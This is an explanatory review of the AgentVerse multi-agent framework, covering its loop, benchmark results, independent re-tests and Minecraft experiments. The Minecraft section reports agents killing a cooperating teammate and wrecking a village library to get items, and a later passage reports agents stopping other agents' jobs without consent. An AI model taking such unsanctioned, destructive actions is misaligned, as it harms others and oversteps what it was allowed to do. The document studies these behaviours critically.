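# AgentVerse: a 2023 framework for groups of language-model agents

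## How AgentVerse assembles and runs a group of agents

AgentVerse is an open-source framework for running groups of language-model agents, described in a 2023 research paper of the same name. An agent is a language model with a role, a task and some way to act, such as writing text, calling a tool or playing a game. When a user sets a task, one agent decides which specialists the task needs. Copies of the model play those specialists, discuss the task and carry out what they agree on. Another agent then judges the result and sends back comments for another attempt. Weize Chen and Yusheng Su led the project at Tsinghua University in Beijing, with co-authors at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and at Tencent. OpenBMB, an open-source AI community, hosts the code. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed.

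In early 2023 the best-known agents worked alone. AutoGPT and BabyAGI wrapped a language model in a program that repeatedly prompted it for the next step towards a goal. Researchers soon tried groups, mostly on the analogy of human teams, where a colleague can take over part of the work or spot a mistake. CAMEL had agents talk to each other in fixed roles, Generative Agents populated a simulated town with them, ChatDev split software development among them, and AutoGen gave programmers a toolkit for building conversations between them. In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier research on groups because each study stuck to a narrow set of tasks and kept the agents' roles the same however the work was going. They proposed a general loop that can change the group's members between attempts. In their comparison of seven frameworks, one other, AutoAgents, also recruited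 its own experts.

### Two programs under one name

The project released its code on 1 May 2023, according to the front page of its code repository (OpenBMB, *AgentVerse*, 2023). The paper followed on 22 August, and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted it in January 2024. The code has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. As of March 2025, the software index Ecosyste.ms listed the latest change to the code as September 2024.

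The early code was a toolkit for simulations, which is still in the repository alongside the program that the paper describes. In one demonstration, one agent plays the professor in a university class and eight play students, who raise their hands and wait to be called on. Another simulates the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray them. In simulations like these, the user sets up a situation, rather than a problem to solve, and watches what the agents do or joins in.

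The paper is about the other half, which OpenBMB labels "task-solving". The two halves came together in one codebase only in October 2023. To use the task-solving half, a person writes a task into a configuration file, supplies a key for OpenAI's models or connects a local model such as Llama, and starts the run.

### The loop, and what its mathematics means

A run has four stages: expert recruitment, collaborative decision-making, action execution and evaluation. If the evaluation is unfavourable, the run returns to recruitment.

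Chen and colleagues formalize this loop as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent in some state takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. Their version has five parts, $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{G})$: the possible states of the agents and their environment, the possible solutions and actions, a transition function that gives the next state, a reward function, and the possible goals. AgentVerse never changes the language models' weights, whereas a reinforcement learner adjusts itself over many trials to collect more reward. The "reward" in AgentVerse is written criticism, and the next round receives the previous answer and the comments on it as text. The notation describes the loop, but none of the paper's results depend on it.

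### Recruiting the experts

A run begins with a goal $g$, written in ordinary language. One agent, the recruiter $M_r$, reads the goal and writes a short role description for each member of the group. AgentVerse puts each description into the prompt of a separate copy of the language model. These copies, called experts, form the group $\mathcal{M} = M_r(g)$. From the second round on, the recruiter is also supposed to take the evaluator's comments into account, though the formula has no term for them.

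The recruiter's short prompt casts the model as the leader of a group and specifies the task, the number of people to recruit and a numbered list as the answer format. Every recruiter prompt printed in the paper illustrates this format with the same sample answer, which lists an electrical engineer, an economist and a lawyer.

Chen and colleagues consider this stage important in setting the upper limit on what a group can do, and they cite research in which diverse human teams did better. The analogy is loose, because a human economist and lawyer know different things, whereas AgentVerse's economist and lawyer are the same model under different instructions. A role description gives the model no new knowledge, but it can still help by steering the model towards considerations it would otherwise have missed, and the paper cites earlier work with language models that suggests this.

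### Two ways to hold a discussion

The experts next have to settle on a decision, $A$, and AgentVerse offers two structures for this.

In the horizontal structure all the agents speak as equals. Each expert $m_i$ puts forward its own decision $a_{m_i}$, and a function $f$ merges them:

$$A = f(\{a_{m_i}\}_i)$$

For tasks that involve tools, the function $f$ is a summariser agent that reads the transcript and lists the sub-task each expert has taken on. The experts speak in a fixed order, and the discussion stops when one of them concludes that everybody has agreed and adds an end marker to its message.

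In the vertical structure, one agent, the solver $m^*$, proposes an answer $a^*_0$, and the others review it. Each reviewer either agrees or explains what is wrong, and the solver revises the answer. This repeats until all the reviewers agree or the discussion reaches a set number of revisions. The decision is the solver's latest answer, $A = a^*_k$, where $k$ is the number of revisions.

In one of the paper's examples of the vertical structure, the agents planned a three-day orientation for newly hired engineers. A chief executive was the solver, and a software engineer, a human-resources professional and a project manager were the reviewers. The solver's first draft gave the second day to training on the company's platform. The software engineer wanted a session on debugging, the other two wanted more about company culture on the first day, and the next draft included both. In the second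 round, two reviewers agreed with the opening draft, while the third kept asking for additions.

The researchers chose between the structures based on the kind of output a task needs. They used the vertical structure for dialogue, creative writing, mathematics, logic puzzles and coding, which each require a single answer. They used the horizontal structure for tool use and the computer game Minecraft, where each agent needs its own job, and they tried both structures for consulting.

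An earlier version of *AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) directly compares the vertical and horizontal structures on grade-school mathematics. The vertical structure scored 81.2%, the horizontal one 77.2% and a single agent 79.6%. After reading the transcripts, the researchers suggested that agents who speak in turn tend to follow a mistake once one of them has made it. Reviewers who comment at the same time do not see each other's comments first, so a majority of sound comments can outweigh a bad one. The gaps are small and come from one dataset, but the explanation is plausible.

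### Acting on the decision and judging the result

In the third stage the agents carry out the decision, which changes the state of the environment:

$$s_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{T}(s_{\text{old}}, A)$$

How the group carries out its decision varies widely by task. For a mathematics problem, the decision is the answer, so there is nothing to carry out. For the coding test with GPT-4, an additional agent writes unit tests, the program runs them, and the results go to the evaluator. For the creative-writing task, which asks for a paragraph containing twenty given concepts, a check lists the missing ones. In tasks that use tools, each expert works as a ReAct agent, alternating written reasoning with tool calls for up to ten turns, after which it must submit a conclusion. In Minecraft, the decision is carried out by copies of Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays the game by breaking a task into sub-goals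 and writing code for them.

Finally the evaluator compares the new state with the goal and writes feedback:

$$r = \mathcal{R}(s_{\text{new}}, g)$$

The framework allows a human evaluator, but the paper's benchmark experiments use another agent. For mathematics, this agent is prompted to act as an experienced teacher who marks the solution 0 or 1 and explains why. For dialogue, it gives advice and eight scores from 0 to 9 for qualities such as relevance and fluency. The prompts include the problem and the proposed solution but no answer key, so the evaluator must judge for itself whether the solution is right, and the run ends if it accepts a wrong answer.

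The released code, which the blogger ahmedalsawi (2025) has walked through, shows when the loop stops. The loop accepts a result if the evaluator answers yes or if every score is at least 8, a threshold described as arbitrary in a code comment. Otherwise it tries again, up to ten rounds by default. If the rounds run out, it returns the latest attempt, even if an earlier one scored higher.

In the released code, the recruiter receives the evaluator's advice and can use it to change the group's membership, although a setting can freeze the group after the first round. The printed recruiter prompt for tool use has a place for this advice, but those for dialogue, mathematics, coding and creative writing include only the task and the number of experts to recruit. If those prompts are complete, the recruiter could not have adapted the group to the evaluator's comments on these four tasks, and any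 change in membership came from randomness in the model's output.

People also decide much of the setup before the run starts. Chen and colleagues set the number of agents by hand, using four for dialogue, coding and creative writing, two or three for tool use, and two for mathematics, because they had noticed that more reviewers led to more mistaken criticism and more correct answers spoiled. They say they would like to automate this choice. They also chose the discussion structure for each task and wrote the evaluator's criteria. In Minecraft they skipped recruitment and made every agent "an experienced Minecraft player". The model's part in recruitment is therefore limited to writing role descriptions for a group whose size and discussion structure people have already chosen.

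### A hydrogen station in Ohio

The fullest illustration of the loop is a consulting task, a request for suggestions on building a compressed hydrogen storage station in Ohio. Chen and colleagues ran it with GPT-4 under two of the three conditions that they use throughout the paper. Group is the whole loop with several agents in the discussion. Solo is the same loop with a single decision-making agent, which still gets the evaluator's comments and a second try. (The remaining condition, CoT, short for chain of thought, is one model reasoning step by step with no loop around it.)

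In the first round of the Group run, the recruiter described a chemical engineer specialising in hydrogen storage and fuel cells, a civil engineer experienced in energy storage facilities, and an environmental scientist. The three agents used the horizontal structure, taking turns to speak in three passes with a summary after each. The chemical engineer brought up the weather, leak detection and new storage materials. The civil engineer proposed a site near the source of the hydrogen and a survey of the soil under the tanks, and the environmental scientist proposed an impact assessment and a plan for waste.

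The evaluator gave novelty its lowest mark. It advised looking at economic feasibility and cost, and recruiting experts in advanced materials and hydrogen fuel cell technology.

The second group consisted of a chemical engineer, an economist and a lawyer, which only partly matched the request. The chemical engineer's description now mentioned advanced materials, as the evaluator had wanted, but no longer mentioned fuel cells. The economist fits the remark about costs, but nothing in the advice, which the paper prints in shortened form, explains why a lawyer was included. An economist and a lawyer are the second and third entries in the sample answer that appears in all the printed recruiter prompts. The paper does not include the prompt for consulting, so we can't tell whether the recruiter was responding to the task or copying its example. Both new members contributed usefully to the discussion.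 The economist asked for a cost-benefit analysis under different hydrogen prices, and the lawyer raised federal and state rules on hazardous materials, as well as Ohio's rules on water rights and noise.

The example ends after the second round, when the evaluator recommended also adding a systems integration expert and a public relations specialist. It is the only worked example in the paper in which the fields of expertise change between rounds. The orientation plan kept the same three kinds of reviewer, and so did a calculator program in the 2023 version.

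The evaluator gave the following scores. The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for the Group run in two places, and the appendix figures are in brackets.

| | Comprehensiveness | Detail | Feasibility | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group, first round | 8 | 7 | 8 (7) | 6 |
| Group, second round | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 (7) |
| Solo, first round | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Solo, second round | 9 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

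Group started slightly behind Solo and finished slightly ahead, by one or two points in total, depending on which figures are right. The discrepancy matters because, under the stopping rule in the released code, the second Group round would count as a success with the main text's scores but a failure with the appendix's.

Chen and colleagues argue for the group mostly from the content of the answers. In the first round, the single agent advised finding "an optimal location", while the group specified soil properties and the stability of the tanks. This comparison supports their case for the first round, but by the second the single agent was also specific. It proposed a digital map of candidate sites, two named types of compressor, two Ohio universities as partners and a state agency to approach for grants. The single agent made one contribution per round, compared with the group's nine.

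The marks come from a language model evaluating the work of other copies of a language model on a single run, and the paper reports no human engineer's opinion of either plan. The user had asked about compressed hydrogen, but much of the group's discussion was about metal hydrides and carbon nanotubes, which store hydrogen in or on a solid material instead of compressing it. The evaluator's printed advice recommended more research into the difficulties of using these materials but did not address whether they belonged in the plan, which suggests why the lack of human review might matter.

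## Whether the group did better than one agent

To measure the framework's benefit, Chen and colleagues ran five sets of problems under the CoT, Solo and Group conditions. They used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no worked examples in the prompts. Solo is the loop with a single decision-maker, so comparing it with CoT shows what recruitment, feedback and retrying add, and comparing it with Group shows what the extra agents add.

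| Task, and what the score counts (%) | GPT-3.5 CoT | GPT-3.5 Solo | GPT-3.5 Group | GPT-4 CoT | GPT-4 Solo | GPT-4 Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (FED): replies that GPT-4 rated above a human's | 81.6 | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.4 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Mathematics (MGSM, in English): grade-school problems solved | 80.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
| Creative writing (Commongen-Challenge): required concepts that appear in the paragraph | 76.6 | 93.6 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
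| Logic grid puzzles: puzzles solved | – | – | – | 59.5 | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Coding (HumanEval): short Python functions that pass their tests | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.6 | 83.5 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

The logic row has no GPT-3.5 scores because the model struggled with the puzzles in early trials.

### The loop helped more than the extra agents

Chen and colleagues write that Solo and Group "consistently outperform" CoT on the first four tasks, whichever model is used. Solo and Group scored higher in 12 of the 14 comparisons. With GPT-3.5, Solo scored half a point below CoT on dialogue, and with GPT-4, Group equalled CoT on mathematics. Some of the 12 leads are very small. MGSM has 250 problems in English, so Group's lead over CoT with GPT-3.5 is a single problem.

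Most of the improvement comes from the loop. Over the nine pairings of task and model in the table, going from CoT to Solo, which adds the loop, raised the score eight times, with a median gain of 2.0 points. Going from Solo to Group, which adds the extra agents, raised it six times and lowered it three times, with a median gain of 1.0. GPT-4's coding scores, which rise most clearly in the paper, follow the same pattern. Of the 164 problems in HumanEval, CoT solved 137, Solo 143 and Group 146. The main results include no repeated runs that would show whether Group's gain of three problems is more than chance.

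Part of the loop's own gain comes from information that the CoT model never received. The biggest jump in the table is GPT-3.5's on creative writing, from 76.6 to 93.6. The loop's automatic check lists the concepts still missing, and the score depends only on including concepts, so the check tells the model exactly how to raise its score. On coding, the loop gained six problems with GPT-4, whose evaluator saw unit-test results, but only one with GPT-3.5, for which the paper mentions no such tests. On mathematics, where the evaluator relied only on its own judgement, the loop gained five problems with GPT-3.5 and two with GPT-4. The logic puzzles fit this explanation less well, since GPT-4 gained 4.5 points there and the paper describes no outside check.

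### When the critic is wrong

With GPT-3.5, the group did worse than the single agent on both creative writing and mathematics. Chen and colleagues found a recurring failure in which an agent starts with the right answer, another agent wrongly criticises it, and the first agent accepts the criticism. They trace roughly 10% of the errors on MGSM to this failure.

GPT-3.5's group got 48 of the 250 problems wrong, so 10% of its errors is about five problems. The group finished four problems behind the single agent, so the failure is about large enough to explain the whole deficit, but removing it would only have brought the group level. The reviewers do not seem to have corrected enough wrong answers to put the group ahead.

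Chen and colleagues did not see this failure in GPT-4, and they conclude that discussion helps once models can resist bad information. On coding, GPT-3.5's group solved two more of the 164 problems than its single agent. They suggest that models are harder to mislead about code because they train on so much of it. That may be right, but such a small difference is weak evidence for it.

Better models still have this problem. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a 2025 paper on debates between models of differing ability, found that models often abandon correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. Accuracy could fall as the debate went on, even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones. Giving way to criticism can also help, as it did in AgentVerse's Minecraft runs when it brought a distracted agent back to its task, so the difficulty for an agent is judging which criticism to accept.

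### How many agents

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the number of agents in the discussion and ran each setting three times. They do not name the model, but the scores are close to GPT-3.5's in the main results. The ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | 81.2 ± 0.6 | 72.3 ± 0.3 | 76.8 ± 0.2 |
| Solo | 83.2 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 1.9 | 78.3 ± 1.0 |
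| Two agents | 82.3 ± 0.2 | 74.8 ± 0.7 | 78.5 ± 0.5 |
| Three agents | 82.8 ± 0.0 | 74.6 ± 1.1 | 78.7 ± 0.5 |
| Four agents | 81.6 ± 1.3 | 74.8 ± 0.6 | 78.2 ± 0.9 |

Chen and colleagues see an upward trend that peaks at three agents, and they attribute the drop at four to inefficient communication. The data are too noisy to support either conclusion. The averages for one, two, three and four agents are all within half a point of each other, and the standard deviations range from 0.5 to 1.0. All four averages are at least 1.4 points above CoT, so the evidence that the loop helps a little is stronger than the evidence that adding agents helps. The single agent had the highest average on mathematics. On coding, every group size beat the single agent by more than a point, but the single agent's three runs varied by more than that.

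The experiment also helps in judging how far to trust the main results. If the model was GPT-3.5, the same CoT set-up scored 73.8 on coding in one place and averaged 72.3 in the other. That 1.5-point difference is larger than five of the nine gaps between Solo and Group in the main results.

### Ten errands with a web browser

The group's widest lead in the paper is on tool use. Chen and colleagues knew of no suitable benchmark, so they wrote ten requests and marked the answers by hand. Each request needs at least two tools, such as a search engine, a web browser or a program for running code. One is for a two-week itinerary in Japan with transport and weather, and another is for a restaurant, a film and a cinema for a date near Tsinghua University. AgentVerse completed nine of the ten requests, while a single ReAct agent completed three.

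In six of its seven failures, the ReAct agent skipped part of the request and stopped early. For the trip to Japan, it listed the sights and left out the trains and the weather. Another user asked about the 24-point game, in which players combine four numbers to make 24. The agent explained the rules and wrote a program to solve the game, but did not suggest similar games, which the user had also requested.

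AgentVerse's group also left out the similar games at first, but found some in the second round after the evaluator pointed out the omission. The paper describes no such check or second attempt for the ReAct agent, so the group had the advantage of extra agents, extra tool calls, an evaluator and a retry all at once. The Solo condition would have separated the effects of these, but Chen and colleagues do not report it for tool use. A single agent might well have completed more of the tasks if it had received feedback on what it had missed.

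The marking is also generous in places. One user wanted to compare the latest Tesla, Ford and Toyota cars on price, range, charging time, safety and after-sales service, and to see the pros and cons of each. AgentVerse's answer states that it did not find the Tesla's price, and it gives no driving range for any of the cars. It still has a tick for prices, and the total reaches nine only if this answer counts as complete. The ReAct agent found the Tesla's price but covered no other make. For a request about home improvement projects, AgentVerse's answer says it has provided step-by-step guides, but the printed text contains none. Its answer about Japan mentions average weather data without giving any.

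The ReAct agent also received some lenient marking. It got credit for daily calorie intake after naming only the size of the deficit to aim for. But it failed a request for recent trends because it covered only products, even though the user had said the trends "could be anything". A stricter marker might fail AgentVerse on two or three more tasks, but AgentVerse would probably still be ahead, so the missing retry is the more serious weakness in the comparison.

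### An independent re-test

Zhang, Cui and colleagues, who had no part in AgentVerse, tested it in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025). They compared five methods in which agents debate or review each other's answers with simpler methods that use one agent. They used nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, and four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1), for a total of 36 pairings of model and benchmark. They repeated each experiment three times and called a result a tie unless the difference from chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting was statistically significant.

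AgentVerse won 5 of its 36 pairings against CoT (13.9%), tied 14 (38.9%) and lost 17 (47.2%). It lost five of eight in mathematics and five of eight in programming. None of the other four methods won more often.

The re-test did reproduce one result from 2023. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentVerse scored 85.6% on HumanEval and CoT scored 78.1%. Zhang and colleagues point out that AgentVerse runs the programs and passes the results back to the agents, which most debate methods don't. But running the programs does not reliably put AgentVerse ahead. On MBPP, another set of short programming problems, it scored 58.9% and CoT scored 62.3%.

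Some of the losses have little to do with the quality of the discussion. *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate* (2025), the same team's post for ICLR's blog track, includes scores for the smaller Llama model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, AgentVerse scored 13.3%, about half of what random guessing would get, while CoT scored 57.5%. On grade-school mathematics, AgentVerse scored 5.5% and CoT 80.1%. The team attributes the low scores to AgentVerse's strict reply format, because the process breaks down when a model departs from it. With this model, AgentVerse trailed CoT by more than 20 points on six of the nine benchmarks, so these breakdowns probably account for about a third of its 17 losses. Without those six, it would still have 11 losses and 5 wins. The formatting failures matter to anyone using the software with a small model, but they don't show whether agents reason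 better together.

The re-test also limited each method to about six model calls per question. One round of AgentVerse would use most of those, with one call for the recruiter, one for the evaluator and several for the discussion, so the retry had little chance to help. Adding agents, up to nine, did not generally improve AgentVerse's results.

### Spending the same effort on one agent

A group makes many more calls to the model than a single CoT answer does, so a fair comparison should let the single agent use as much computation. Chen and colleagues had no such baseline. Zhang and colleagues used self-consistency, which asks one model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. This method suits questions with a single correct answer, so they could not use it on the two programming benchmarks. With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beat AgentVerse on all seven of the others,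 including grade-school mathematics (95.7% to 92.7%) and the harder MATH benchmark (74.0% to 64.5%). Self-consistency also improved with more computation, whereas the debate methods either did not improve steadily as they processed more text or still scored below self-consistency.

To see where the debate methods went wrong, Zhang and colleagues compared their answers, question by question, with those of a model that answered without debate. AgentVerse corrected many mistakes but also overturned many correct answers. This is what one would expect if the wrong-critic failure of 2023 persisted in newer models. A majority vote is less exposed to this problem because each sample is generated without access to the others, so one bad argument can't spread.

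Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Bounds of LLM Reasoning*, found that a single agent with a strong prompt nearly matched the best discussion method across a wide range of reasoning tasks. Discussion did better only when the prompt contained no worked examples. Chen and colleagues ran all their experiments without examples, so they tested AgentVerse in the condition most favourable to a group. Adding a few worked examples to the CoT prompt might have closed some of the small gaps in their results.

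### Mixing different models

Zhang and colleagues think debate can be made to work by using different models instead of copies of one. Each time an agent speaks, their program randomly picks either GPT-4o-mini or the larger Llama 3.1. With this mixture, AgentVerse averaged 74.0% across the nine benchmarks, compared with 75.7% and 68.4% when it ran on each model separately. The mixture beat the average of those two scores but not the better one. The simplest debate method in the test gained more from mixing and reached 76.7%, higher than with either model alone. Zhang and colleagues suspect that elaborate frameworks such as AgentVerse are worse at combining the strengths of different models.

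The later version of the paper calls mixing models a "universal antidote", which is too strong because the comparison behind it uses CoT's average over the two models, 72.5%. GPT-4o-mini reasoning by itself averaged 77.0% on the same nine benchmarks, slightly more than the best mixed group. Someone with access to both models would have done at least as well by using the better one without debate. In the blog post's tests, too, some combinations of models helped and others did not.

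Theory nevertheless suggests that variety matters. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, cite findings that when agents are identical and all update their beliefs in the same way, debate leaves the expected share of correct answers unchanged. They argue that ordinary debate lacks two things that help people deliberate, different starting views and an honest signal of each speaker's confidence. AgentVerse's recruiter tries to supply different views through role descriptions, but its loop has no step in which the experts report their confidence.

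### Whether benchmarks are the right test

Chen and colleagues attribute the small difference between Group and Solo to the benchmarks, which each test a narrow ability and give a group little chance to use the differences among its members. Zhang and colleagues largely agree. One of their examples is a question about a shop's percentage markup on a $180 television, which takes a single piece of knowledge. They want tests that need several kinds of expertise, but concede that it is hard to determine objectively how much knowledge a question requires.

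The reply is reasonable, but if benchmarks cannot show what a group is good at, the 2023 scores are also poor support for the paper's claim that groups outperform a single agent. The scores do not fit this explanation well either, since GPT-4's largest gain from extra agents, 2.5 points, came on logic grid puzzles, where it is hard to see what a variety of professions would contribute.

In another open-ended example, besides the hydrogen station, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write a calculator program, both as a group and as a single agent. The group included an interface designer and a software tester, and its calculator accepted keyboard input, distinguished its buttons by colour and handled errors better than the single agent's. The evaluator gave both programs 9 for completeness and 9 for functionality. For readability and robustness, it gave the group's final version 9 on each and the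 single agent's 8. Assigning roles evidently can prompt suggestions that a single agent would not have made. But the comparison covers only one program from each side, and, as with the hydrogen station, all the marks came from the model itself. A convincing test would use many such tasks, allow the single agent as many model calls as the group, and have people mark the results without knowing which system produced them.

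## What the agents did together in Minecraft

The paper's other main evidence comes from Minecraft, a video game in which players gather raw materials and craft them into tools and other objects. Chen and colleagues had groups of agents make paper, paintings, books and bookshelves, then read the transcripts to see how the agents dealt with one another. They report three patterns, which they call volunteer, conformity and destructive behaviours, and describe them as emergent, meaning that they had not set out to program them.

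Each agent combines a language model with a copy of Voyager, which controls the character in the game and runs on the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The language model is given the role of an experienced Minecraft player. Two or three of these models discuss the task in the horizontal structure, and another agent extracts each player's assignment from the conversation. The assignment then goes to that player's copy of Voyager. For "Kill 3 cows", for example, Voyager might first collect wood and craft planks, a stick, a crafting table and a sword.

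According to the paper, play stops once an agent completes its assignment or all the agents have used up five attempts. The next discussion starts from a list of what each agent is carrying and which sub-tasks it completed or failed. This list replaces the evaluator's written criticism. The paper mentions no check on damage done along the way.

### Making a bookshelf

The fullest example follows three agents, Alice, Bob and Charlie, as they make a bookshelf. A bookshelf takes six wooden planks and three books. The books take three pieces of leather and nine sheets of paper, and the paper takes nine sugar canes. Alice opened the first discussion by listing these amounts and suggesting that they split the work three ways. Bob took on the planks, Charlie the leather and Alice the sugar cane.

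After the first round of play, only Bob had succeeded. Bob encouraged the other two to try again, and Alice asked Bob to help look for sugar cane. Once they had enough, Alice proposed that all three hunt for leather. The next round produced one piece, and Alice reminded Charlie, who had been crafting other things, to concentrate on leather. By the fifth discussion the group had all its materials. Bob and Charlie agreed to give their leather to Alice, who would make the books and then the bookshelf. (The paper credits two messages in this last discussion to the wrong speakers.)

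The plan was sound and the group finished the task, but it gathered more material than it needed. By Bob's count, the agents ended up with 22 sugar canes and six pieces of leather, when nine canes and three pieces were enough. Alice already had three of the pieces of leather, so the others didn't need to hand theirs over.

The paper doesn't report how long one agent would have taken, so the example doesn't show that three agents were faster. In the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues point out that luck complicates this comparison, because a single agent might find cows quickly while a group finds none. Many repeated runs would have reduced the effect of luck. *VillagerAgent* (2024) introduced a Minecraft benchmark for groups of agents, on which its framework outperformed AgentVerse.

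### Volunteering

Chen and colleagues describe agents volunteering their time, materials and help. In one task, Alice and Bob had to make paper from three sugar canes. Alice suggested that one gather the canes while the other got ready to craft, but Bob replied that it would be more efficient for both to gather. Later, Alice had the canes and Bob had the crafting table, so Alice offered to drop the canes for Bob to pick up. In the bookshelf run, Alice and Bob helped Charlie search for leather.

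These were sensible suggestions, but the agents may have been instructed to make them. The paper does not include the discussion prompt for Minecraft, and Chen and colleagues keep the code for that experiment in a separate branch of their repository. The paper does include the prompt for tool use, which tells agents to coordinate "in a highly efficient manner" and divide the work so they can do it in parallel. It also allows two agents to take the same sub-task if that is faster, and invites them to propose a better plan when they find a colleague's plan poor. Bob's suggestion about the sugar canes fits both of these provisions.

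The tool-use prompt also calls the other agents "players", an odd word for a group searching the web, which suggests that the prompts for the two experiments shared some wording. If the Minecraft agents did receive similar instructions, Bob was following them when he made the offer, so the offer was not "emergent".

The rules of the experiment also created occasions to help. If a round ends when the first agent finishes, that agent enters the next discussion with nothing to do while its teammates still have work left. It loses nothing by helping them, because all the agents are trying to make the same item. In the bookshelf run, Bob helped with the sugar cane because Alice asked, rather than volunteering. The transcripts show that GPT-4 could work out from a conversation who was free and what was missing, and reassign the work. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, since it gives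 no counts for any of the three behaviours and no total for the runs the examples came from.

Later measurements suggest that agents often fail to contribute when nobody assigns them work. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 16 agents, each working for a different researcher. The agents shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs and could message one another to decide which jobs mattered most. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82% to 25%.

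Inactivity was one of several problems associated with low scores. Groups running on Claude Opus 5 averaged 30% of the value of the best possible schedule, compared with 64% for a single agent serving all the researchers. When Paliskara and colleagues added an agent to direct the others, scores for the two Claude models rose at every group size.

These agents had different users to satisfy, whereas the Minecraft agents shared one goal. AgentVerse also gives every agent a turn to speak and an assignment, so agents can't easily sit out. This fixed procedure may explain some of the cooperation that the paper attributes to the agents' willingness to help.

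### Conformity

The paper's example of conformity is Charlie returning to the search for leather. Alice remarked that Charlie had been busy crafting when the group needed leather, and Charlie replied, "I realize I got sidetracked with other tasks". Chen and colleagues write that both Alice and Bob criticised Charlie, but in the printed transcript Bob only agrees with Alice's plan and asks whether Charlie accepts it.

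Charlie may not have strayed from the task. The paper's example of how Voyager prepares to kill cows consists mostly of crafting and ends with a sword. Chen and colleagues write that Charlie's items did not contribute directly to the task, but they don't list the items, and a sword would also contribute only indirectly. Voyager decides what to craft, so the model that apologised had not chosen the items. Charlie had two pieces of leather by the next discussion, but had been assigned to find leather all along, so this is weak evidence that the criticism changed anything.

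The label "conformity" is also a problem. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity, people answered easy questions after hearing everyone else in the room give the same wrong answer. Charlie's teammates, by contrast, were right about what the group needed, and Charlie had already agreed to the plan, so it is unclear whether Charlie was conforming or just being sensible. In one passage of the 2023 version, Chen and colleagues list "regulation" as a positive behaviour alongside volunteering, and that term describes this exchange better. AgentVerse has a clearer example of conformity in the mathematics runs, where agents gave up correct answers after a wrong criticism.

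Researchers have since adapted Asch's experiment for language models. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a model sees that seven previous participants all gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and must then answer without writing out any reasoning. The paper compares the models with Asch's participants, who went along with a unanimous group on about 32% of the critical trials. Unlike the Minecraft example, this design has a group that is known to be wrong and a rate to compare with.

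*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed, readily when the group's answer resembled their own and hardly at all when it was far from it. Ten peers often had no more influence than five, and in many cases had less. The paper concludes that a few agents could lead a model astray through a series of small, plausible steps. This matters for AgentVerse because its groups are small and their discussions proceed by successive revisions. The results also suggest that adding sound reviewers may not do much to outweigh a bad one.

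### Destruction

In one run, Alice asked Bob to drop some wool and four sticks so that Alice could craft a painting. Bob agreed, but Alice's character then killed Bob's and collected the items that fell. In another run, Bob had failed to craft three books and told Alice that it would keep trying. Bob's character then broke up a village library and took the books.

Chen and colleagues interpret both acts as attempts to be more efficient. That is a guess about motive, because the paper describes each act in one line and omits Voyager's sub-goals and code. Those would show whether killing Bob was part of the plan or an accident, such as code that attacked the wrong target. It is also hard to see what Alice gained, since Bob had just agreed to hand over the items.

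Neither conversation contains any proposal to do harm. Voyager receives the assignment that the extracting agent writes, and the paper does not mention it receiving the conversation as well. If Alice's assignment was only to craft a painting, the program controlling her character had no information that Bob was about to drop the materials. The fault therefore probably lies in Voyager or in the handover to it. A single Voyager agent could also have broken up the library. Chen and colleagues could have checked this by giving Voyager the same assignments alone, but they report no such test. Without one, there is little reason to attribute the destruction to interaction between agents.

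In the library incident, the agents seem to have taken a shortcut to a loosely stated goal. Their task was to obtain books, the feedback listed what they were carrying, and the paper mentions no instruction to leave villages intact. It may also have been ordinary play, since Minecraft lets players break almost anything and a library is an obvious source of books. Killing a cooperative teammate is harder to excuse that way, although death in the game is usually temporary.

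Chen and colleagues worry that such behaviour could endanger people if similar agents worked in the real world. Two incidents in a game, where destruction is normal and mostly harmless, are poor evidence of how likely that is. The system's design is a better reason for concern, because one model makes agreements, a separate program that may not receive them carries out the actions, and the feedback covers only the results. An agent that books travel or manages servers could have the same design.

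The computing-budget experiment offers a closer look at agents that take resources from one another, because its agents could stop or shrink each other's jobs. Paliskara and colleagues found that the GPT and Qwen models often did this without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Claude Sonnet 5 did it 0.59 times per run and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so here the shortcut does seem to have paid off. The large differences between models in the same situation also suggest that the choice of model matters as much as the group. (A Claude model judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.)

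They also studied what happens when an agent acts before it has read what others have told it. Personal assistants for 4, 8 or 16 people edited a shared food order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94–99% of the completed runs, someone had sent the request to the assistant that placed the order, or that assistant's own user had made it. But the assistant's model had read the request in only 47–67% of runs. The group honoured 56–68% of the requests that the model had read and 19–36% of those it had not.

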